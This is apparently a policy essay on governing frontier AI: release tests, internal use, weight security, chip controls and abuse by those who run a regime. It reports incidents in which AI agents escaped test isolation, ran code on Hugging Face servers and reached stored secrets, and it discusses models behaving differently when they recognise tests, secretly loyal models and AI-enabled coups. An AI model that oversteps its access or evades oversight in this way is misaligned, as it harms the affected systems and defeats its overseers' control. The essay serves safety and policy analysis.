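The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to the public. A release test might have examined that model, but probably with the instructions and safeguards that customers get. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the company's normal product software.

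This is good news for customers, but it also means a release test could easily miss the problem. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 1 of every 200 runs in the research setting and 1 of every 20,000 in the product. A developer that tested the product 10,000 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no attacks. It could then release the model while its own researchers kept using the more dangerous version.

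A release rule could have helped later. OpenAI stopped training models derived from the research model once it understood what had happened. If it hadn't noticed, a behaviour test before release might have found the same habits in a product. But if a law requires capability tests, developers will more often run powerful models with safeguards switched off.

The rules that would have mattered most in July govern a developer's own use of its models. If OpenAI had been required to halt any test in which agents got around their isolation, it would have had to stop in June, about two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

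Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions while running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by such incidents. By then, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

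There is reason to expect misalignment to do harm before release, because a developer's own agents often have fewer safeguards and better access to its computers than customers' agents do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's internal use, at least for misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain situations.

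Before a model is released, only the developer's own staff and people who steal it can misuse it. A check at release therefore comes at about the right time for misuse, but too late for much of the danger from misalignment.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Of a developer's internal uses for a new model, people worry most about using it to help build the next one. If the new model is misaligned, it could pass on its faults or sabotage the work. If it is merely very good at research, progress could become too fast for any testing to keep up.

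In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait is one of several voluntary steps towards a law he wants, which would also include "speed limits" on self-improving AI and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

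The 14-day wait adds a check at a point that release rules don't cover. It is a small enough burden that competitors might copy it, and evaluators could use the time to find a serious fault before the model has influenced its successor. But it wouldn't have prevented anything like the July break-in, which happened during testing, because developers would still be testing the model during the wait. The break-in also grew out of habits that the agents had learned in training.

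Two weeks is also short. It is apparently enough time for an outsider to check whether a developer's account is plausible, but not to build an independent one. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for two weeks (10 business days) and called the result a preliminary assessment. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could review and edit the text.

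Evaluators can have more time before release. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. However, it tested an early version, and the longer the gap between test and release, the more the developer may change the model in between.

The value of the wait depends mostly on what Anthropic does if the evaluators are still unsure on the fourteenth day. If the period always ends in approval, it would delay research slightly and do little else. Keeping the model out of capabilities research until the evaluators have answered certain questions would be a much stronger rule, but it would also delay research much more.

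### The case for testing

Testing is still useful, because capability tests have found real abilities. Outside security firms reviewed software flaws found by Anthropic's models and confirmed the great majority, so the models' skill at finding flaws was not just a product of artificial tests.

Developers also act on test results. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Without capability tests, the company would have little basis for deciding which uses needed the restricted version.

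Most complaints about timing concern when developers test, and developers can test earlier. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests throughout a model's life, including on models it will never release but will use internally or to train other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review before internal deployment. A regulator could require developers to do both.

Developers can also keep checking after deployment by monitoring what models do in real use. This gives them a larger sample, because nobody can stage three billion trials but a popular model may have that many conversations. It also reduces the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, since the situations are real. When OpenAI re-examined past runs, it found that its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before a model carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones, though this finding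 has the benefit of hindsight. Monitoring works best for harms that people can notice and reverse, so it would help little if the first failure were a catastrophe.

### Evidence that would justify trusting an alignment test

The most direct evidence would be that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test. Researchers can look for this by weakening the model's internal signals of recognition and running the test again. Anthropic did such experiments for the Mythos Preview card. If a model behaved just as well in the second test, its good behaviour in the first would be more convincing. Researchers would also need to show that they had suppressed the recognition and not just made the model worse at everything.

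Auditors should also be able to catch models known to be bad. To test this, one team could train some models with a hidden harmful aim, mix them with normal models and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. The rule from the 10,000 trials applies here too, so auditors who caught 30 out of 30 bad models could still be missing about 10%. Catching 300 out of 300 would bring that down to about 1%, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Anthropic appears to share this caution, as its *Risk Report* rates severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" overall, but only "somewhat unlikely" on the evidence from deliberately bad training alone.

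A good test should also predict how a model will behave in use. Before using a new model internally, a developer could publish the rate of misbehaviour it expects, and outsiders could compare this with the incidents that monitoring finds over the following months. A test that predicted accurately for several generations of models, including some that misbehaved often, would deserve considerable trust for the next one. It would deserve less if the next model were much more capable, because abilities and behaviour can change suddenly as models grow.

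All of this requires more access than outsiders have had. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An alignment test has to answer both questions, but even OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the model that could have helped to answer them.

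## Whether weights can be kept from thieves and chips from tampering

Even a reliable test provides little information about a model once a thief has copied its weights and removed the safeguards. The other two regimes depend on security just as much. A single international project would lose its monopoly as soon as another government had its weights. A flexHEG device can't protect weights or accurately report a chip's work once somebody has extracted its secret key.

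If a government combined parts of all three regimes, many of those parts would rely on the same chips and data centres, so one flaw could defeat several protections meant to make up for each other's failures. For example, intruders who found a way to read data from one widely used AI chip might be able to steal the project's weights, forge the reports it sends to inspectors and run a tested model without its safeguards.

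### Five levels of security

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND (2024). They interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels according to the type of attacker each is meant to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
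| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations that a top state can run more than 100 times a year |
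| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most |

SL2 mostly requires a company to apply good ordinary security practice everywhere. At SL3, the company must assume an attacker may already be inside, so it cuts the number of people with access and makes them use software that hinders copying. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary hardware at critical points and physically limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers.

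The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing, an attacker would get through two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time and eight layers less than 0.01% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. One corrupt administrator who controls several of them could undo most of the benefit.

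The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about whether a company has to cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens.

### Where developers stand in 2026

In 2024, RAND concluded that Security Level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says best practice at frontier developers still falls short of SL5. The institute expects that, on the present path, AI will start automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

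It is harder to say which of the lower levels each company has reached. A 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no particular measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those policies may have changed since, and a company can do more than it promises.

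Companies have a good reason to say little about their defences, because the details would help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some information for this reason, though all full-time employees and the board can read the full version. The public therefore has to trust what a company says about its security.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to work on the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

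A task force of engineers and security specialists is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

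### What the highest level would cost

The draft standard would place systems that use the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Staff would have to test and sign every piece of code before it ran there. Critical operations would need approval from two people. A physical limit on outgoing data would make the weights slow to copy even if every other defence failed.

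A model the size of Amazon's Ergo takes up about 1.1 terabytes. If only 100 kilobytes a second could leave the enclave, a thief would need about four months to copy it. That limit would also let out roughly 25,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, which might be enough for a company's own researchers, but a service with millions of users would need far more. If the limit were 100 times higher, the thief could finish in about 31 hours.

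Some of RAND's experts called these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right, depending on whether the model is used by a research team or the public.

RAND found that developers need more research before they can serve customers from a model protected at SL5, which is a serious problem for a regime built around release. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider SL5 for an internal model that is close to automating AI research. A company could then keep its most valuable model at SL5 and sell a weaker one under looser protection, but it would have to accept that a state might steal the weaker one.

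Each enclave also has to fit in one building, and large data transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across several sites might then be infeasible or require very different methods from today's.

The Institute for Progress proposal estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is large but not out of proportion to the industry. The government would own them and would first build small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them. Companies are unlikely to pay for all this themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because a rival that spends less on security can move faster.

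The amount of research time lost is less certain. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A single pause to improve security therefore seems unlikely to delay research much. Working behind an air gap could cause a much longer delay if it slowed experiments, because the slowdown would last as long as the air gap did.

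### Thefts and break-ins so far

RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of a frontier model leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

In the best-known case of 2026, people used a model without permission, but no one has reported that they stole its weights. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group from a private chat forum got access on the day of the announcement, partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

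This is less serious than losing the weights, because Anthropic could still close the accounts. But a malicious group could have done harm in the meantime without defeating any of the defences around the weights.

Outside companies were also involved in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a mistake in the setup of an outside tester's systems gave Anthropic's models internet access, and the models then got into real computers without authorisation. Compulsory testing would involve more outside companies.

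A misaligned model can act as an insider. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that during the July break-in, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Such secrets typically include passwords and access keys, which a spy would also want. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states and against misaligned models to overlap substantially, although their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

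The lack of a publicly confirmed theft by a state is only weak reassurance. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

### How ready the chip controls are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from April 2026, rates each mechanism by how much work it still needs. A "near-term" mechanism needs more engineering but no fundamental breakthrough.

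| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term in software; a strongly tamper-resistant version needs more research | Someone who extracts the chip's key could fake its location |
| Counting a chip's operations | Needs research and development | Engineers designed today's counters for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner |
| Operating licences | Existing security features could support a basic version soon; one that resists states needs more research | The owner has physical possession of the chip |
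| FlexHEG in a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs research and development | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Human inspection | Usable now | Inspectors can't watch every site all the time |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. The study cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full set of on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the firms had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034.

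In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could immediately count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none are removed. Most of the technical alternatives they examined needed years of research. Physical access can often replace missing technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

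Existing secure hardware has a mixed record. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's processors, and tests of systems built on Arm's equivalent have found design flaws and crashes. The security features on Nvidia's H100 keep cloud customers' data separate but don't protect the chip from physical attacks. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Commercial chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Some security hardware has its encryption methods built in, so owners would have to replace the hardware if one of those methods proved weak.

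The feasibility study argues that perfect protection is unnecessary. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A state could probably open individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but opening thousands would be impractical. A weakness planted by a state during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, according to the study, since it could affect a whole production run. The study suggests a standard of tamper evidence, in which an owner may be able to break into a chip but can't hide the break-in from a later inspection.

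This standard suits an agreement to limit training. If China or the United States opened its own chips and inspectors noticed, the other country could respond before the cheating made much difference. The standard doesn't suit the protection of weights, because discovering a break-in doesn't recover the stolen file. A malicious group with a smuggled chip may also never face an inspection. An enclosure that is good enough for counting operations could therefore be inadequate for guarding a dangerous model.

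### Chips that a new rule would miss

A rule for new chips would not immediately affect the ones people already own. Petrie and Aarne expected older chips to stay useful at the frontier for about three to four years, and those chips would remain useful for running models much longer. Scher and Thiergart hoped engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG for existing chips in under two years. Almost a year and a half later, the April 2026 study still listed flexHEG as needing research and development.

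Smuggled chips are harder to count. The study documents re-export through third countries, though Belfield thought in 2024 that fairly few chips were being diverted. Customs data can reveal suspicious trade routes. A chip that needs regular licences would eventually stop working for a smuggler, but only if the licensing device was in the chip before it was smuggled.

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling Nvidia chips by renting them in a data centre abroad, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are where they should be. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time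 between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

Enforcing such a rule depends on data centre owners knowing who their customers are and what those customers are doing. In cooperative conditions, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Customers can also spread the work across several companies, each of which sees only part of it.

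Finally, an American rule can't put devices on chips that Huawei makes in China. For now, this gap in coverage is larger for running models than for training at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

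However, the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Any regime meant to control who runs models will therefore need China's cooperation. The April study also warns that overly strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese chips. Once several countries can make advanced chips, no small group of governments can require a device in every chip.

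### Chipmakers' objections and the law

Congress has still not passed the Chip Security Act or any other chip-location law. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

The industry's complaint that location tracking may be infeasible is weak, at least for a basic version. Nvidia has privately admitted that it could do the tracking, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that software checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks would need only several dozen servers worldwide. The complaint that the checks are untested is fairer, since a determined smuggler would try to extract the chip's key.

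Nvidia has argued publicly that building backdoors and off-switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown. Anyone who stole the signing keys from the authority controlling the switch might be able to disable huge numbers of chips at once, and countries that import chips would worry that the authority itself could disable theirs. The objection is much weaker against a location check that reports only a chip's general position and can't turn it off. Spreading control of an off-switch among several governments would also help, but nobody has worked out a detailed design yet.

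### How much leakage each danger allows

A regime that tracks a million chips like the H100 and loses 1% of them would be missing 10,000. If all of those went to one secret project and ran at 40% of full speed, they would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The project would have to hide a large building, its electricity supply and its staff for most of a year.

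If smugglers instead sold the chips in lots of sixteen, 625 groups could each run a model the size of Ergo. Each group would need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a fast home charger supplies to an electric car. Inspectors would have very little chance of finding them all.

Losing 1% of chips might be tolerable in a regime meant to prevent rival frontier projects, but far too much in one meant to prevent misuse by controlling chips. Even one theft of model weights may be too many, because the thief can make unlimited copies.

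The contrast isn't perfect. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to split a training run among many modest data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would be harder to spot. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. One stolen copy could also cause an accident if the model were capable of escaping control and the thief ran it carelessly. And a model that can automate AI research could help a state that already has plenty of chips build a successor to that model.

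RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some research methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A better training method is of limited use to a small group with few chips, but it could save a rival frontier project a great deal of time. A government therefore has to protect what researchers know if it wants to slow down rivals, but should protect the weights first if it mainly fears terrorists.

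### Tests that would settle whether the security is attainable

The most direct test of weight security is to try to steal the weights. The Institute for Progress proposal calls for American intelligence and military agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers can't reproduce all of these techniques. The pilot data centres would be a good place to start, because engineers could learn from a failure there before the government spent tens of billions on full-scale sites.

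A few successful defences would be weak evidence of security. If the attackers failed in all eight exercises over two years, the true chance of success could still be as high as 31% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level used for model tests. A real adversary might also spend years on one operation. Auditors should therefore look at how far each attack got and how quickly staff noticed it, as well as whether anyone reached the weights.

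Governments could give finished chips to several independent laboratories and pay them to extract a key, forge a location or make a chip undercount its work. Some of the laboratories should have the equipment a state would have. Publishing the cost and time of each successful attack, but not the method, would show whether cheating was cheaper than complying. A second team could then examine opened and untouched chips, without knowing which were which, to find out whether tampering leaves evidence.

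Chip tracking needs its own trial. Officials could secretly remove some registered chips from cooperating data centres and record how many of the missing chips inspectors noticed, and how soon. They could also hire engineers to disguise training runs as other work. The April study found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and inspectors would need those before they could treat an unusual electricity bill as grounds for a search.

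## Misuse by those who run the regime

Good security keeps outsiders from using a powerful model, but the people who run the regime can still misuse it. Officials might use it against their political opponents, or a leading state might use it to dominate its partners. The controls that keep terrorists from getting the model also prevent everyone else from having one as powerful.

Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures for their risk of misuse and of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate a project run by the US government "Low" for misuse but "High" for lock-in, and lightly regulated private development "High" for misuse but only "Mid" for lock-in. These ratings are only judgements, but Barnett and Scher also give a halt, which is MIRI's own plan, a "Mid" for lock-in, no better than private development.

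### What insiders could do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them could obey one person. A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until a system with the same secret loyalty was running part of an army. Or a project's leaders could keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

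Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a plotter wouldn't need the whole army. A plotter wouldn't need a monopoly on AI either, although Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher with only one frontier project. They advise governments to avoid centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

They also recommend auditing models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and making security strong enough to stop senior executives, whom ordinary security plans tend to trust. Hastings-Woodhouse says a central project should prepare a response to an internal power grab, as it would for stolen weights, and should separate the staff who measure risks from the staff who manage those risks.

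### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

In the Forethought plan for a project modelled on Intelsat, votes depend on equity, the share of the project that each member owns.

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A major decision, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

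The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need the support of at least five other founders, and even that might not be enough. If the eight smaller founders owned equal shares, the United States and five of them would have about 61% of the votes and would need another 5.3 percentage points from others.

This gives the allies real influence. The four founders chosen for their role in chipmaking could together block a major decision, so the five that already share intelligence would need the support of at least one of them. Countries that joined later would have much less power. The nine founders would hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agreed, China and every other later member together couldn't stop them.

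The plan's draft treaty is weaker. It leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which don't include changing the 10^27 FLOP limit or letting a member train a model above it. On that wording, the United States could apparently use its simple majority to let itself train a rival model outside the project. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the other members couldn't punish the United States for breaking the rules without its votes.

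### Equity that carries no votes

Companies could buy equity but wouldn't get votes, and the plan doesn't explain how this affects the count. Suppose companies bought all 23 points on offer and the project counted only the 77 points that still carried votes. The American share would then be:

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then hold more than two-thirds of the votes, so it could carry every major decision alone under the draft treaty. It would reach this position once companies owned 22 points. The same could happen on the first day, before anyone had bought the points on offer. If the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, which the draft leaves unclear, companies would need to own only 12.

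The project could instead require two-thirds of all equity, counting shares that carry no votes. If only the founders could vote, they would hold 67% of the equity and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision. The draft doesn't specify whether the two-thirds is of all equity or only voting equity, so the same shares could give the United States sole control or give nearly every founder a veto.

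The treaty could avoid this by fixing the American share at 52% of the votes, regardless of how much companies own. Restoring the founders' rule matters more, because the United States would then need five other founders under any method of counting.

There is some precedent for a dominant country accepting limits like these. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in the satellite organisation and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In 1973, permanent agreements capped the American share at 40%.

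MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s, it was easier for the United States to promise future concessions on satellites because everyone expected its lead to shrink. But an AGI project might increase its lead, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to make the same trade.

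### Kill switches and divided weights

The United States could ignore the project's votes, because half the computing power would be on American soil and American companies might well do the development. The Forethought plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and divide them so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

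One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. The project would choose a secret key and a polynomial curve of degree five whose height at zero is the key. Each founder would receive one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key. The United States would need five partners, as it would under the voting rule. However, six other founders with a copy of the encrypted file could unlock it over American objections, which the voting rule wouldn't allow.

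Dividing the key protects a model in storage, but the chips need usable weights to run or train it, and whoever controls the building may be able to extract those weights. The protection therefore also depends on tamper-resistant hardware, which can't yet reliably withstand an attacker with a state's resources.

A kill switch has to take effect before someone copies the weights to another site. The other founders would need to learn of an American takeover quickly, and American guards must not be able to disconnect the switch. If each founder could use it alone, any one government could also threaten to shut down the whole project to get its way. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This version would give the allies less power to blackmail the project, but it would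 leave the American chips running.

### Who changes the rules on chips

A flexHEG regime would need a way to update its rules, and whoever controlled the updates could abuse that power. In an appendix to their international security report, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving it to a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The manufacturer would build the approvers' public keys into each device, and the device would accept a new rule only if every approver had signed it.

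Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard for one government to impose rules for political reasons, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI effectively decide how strict the rules can be. Decisions would be faster if fewer approvals were needed, but a majority could then pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason.

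Rules would expire, perhaps after only a month at first, so that an owner couldn't refuse an update and keep running old software with a known flaw. But if the approvers couldn't agree on new rules in time, every device would lock down. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the new rules and so disable everyone else's chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the old rules. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

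| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could freeze the chips by refusing | Who could secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

The last column matters because an approver might publicly sign a stricter rule and then quietly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but also makes it easier to freeze the chips. Keeping each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates might help, though nobody has worked out the details.

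A baseline ruleset would limit the damage from a freeze by letting an expired device fall back on a small set of permanent permissions instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare these permissions to a bill of rights. Small clusters of chips could run anything, and larger ones might be able to keep running models the approvers had already accepted as safe. Officials could then never ban small models everywhere or switch off a hospital's approved system. Frontier research would still stop, so a veto would remain a powerful threat against a state that depended on that research.

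These permissions would protect some criminals along with everyone else. The permitted cluster size is meant to be near the computing power that malicious people could get anyway, so the extra danger might be small. A baseline ruleset would also be very hard to build into early versions of the device.

Some people might welcome the ability to freeze research because they think a technology this dangerous should advance only with every major power's consent. This view is easier to defend if research chips are separate from the chips that run finished models. Otherwise, a dispute over research could also stop ordinary services.

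### Switching off chosen chips

A fixed rule, such as a limit on training computation, applies to every device that carries it, whereas an operating licence lets an official refuse renewal to a single owner. That owner could be a smuggler, or a newspaper that had published something embarrassing, and the official might never have to state the real reason. A fixed rule can also be unfair, but its makers have to get the other approvers to sign it, and the people it affects can compare their treatment with everyone else's.

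Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. This would protect a dissident well if the states were rivals, but a criminal would also need only one careless or friendly government to grant a licence. Location checks leave less room for abuse, because the servers that confirm where a chip is can restrict a place without singling out a device within it.

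Verification gives officials no such switch, and an owner can refuse an unlawful demand for proof. The danger of abuse therefore comes mainly from enforcement, which is the version of the regime needed against malicious users.

### Approval as a reward or a punishment

Under a testing law, companies keep their own models, so officials have less to seize, but they gain the power to grant or withhold approval. An agency could refuse a company that had criticised the president, or approve a friendly one on weak evidence. It could also delay its decision. With rivals so close behind, a company might lose its lead after a three-month delay, and no one would have to justify a refusal.

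Whether a company can challenge such a decision depends on the law that officials use. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 come under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on when they ask courts to overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A testing law should therefore make its own procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds, as the FRONTIER Act would for catastrophic risk, and let courts review the decision.

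The agency should also have to publish its criteria before a company submits a model, apply the same tests to comparable models and give written reasons for its decisions. A deadline would limit delay. If the company could release the model once the deadline passed, as in OpenAI's blueprint, a slow agency might allow a dangerous model to be released. But if missing the deadline meant automatic refusal, a hostile agency could block a model by doing nothing. It would be better to send undecided cases to a court or an independent panel with its own short deadline.

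Constitutional law also offers some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against regulated companies to punish or suppress speech they dislike. But this motive is difficult to prove, because officials can cite a plausible safety concern about almost any frontier model. Favouritism is even harder to challenge, because the favoured company won't sue and its rivals may never see the evidence. Publishing the main test results for every approved model would help rivals notice favouritism.

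The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), argues for narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This favours tests for misuse over tests for misalignment, because misuse tests are harder to abuse politically. A tester can show that a model wrote a working attack on a power station, and a court can examine the evidence. Without an agreed test for loss of control, officials have far more room to favour one company over another when they decide whether a developer has done enough to prevent it.

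Barak also worries about what governments do with models after approving them. An AI system won't resign or leak documents when an official tells it to investigate the government's opponents. Barak wants legislatures, courts and the press to have strong AI of their own, and doesn't want to rely on the model's good character, because a model inside a classified system may not know enough to recognise a power grab. An AI monitor could read far more secret material than a human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

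### One project or several companies

Supporters of an international project argue that leaving AGI to companies could concentrate power too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an intelligence explosion so fast that the first developer could dominate the world. A private developer's chief executive or board would probably control its AGI, and the executive might outwit or ignore the board. At best, the largest shareholders would hold power. If several governments were in charge and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

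This is a good argument for preferring several governments to one, but a weaker argument for preferring governments to companies. Forethought considers a company the least likely developer to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has an army and can step in. The United States could restrain a company much more easily than anyone could restrain the United States.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing developers have both the expertise and the motive to expose one another's abuses. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives more people access to them. A single project could promise outside checks and wide access, but its leaders could reverse these policies once they had enough power. The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful overall. MacAskill has also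 become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks a fairly mild intelligence explosion is more likely.

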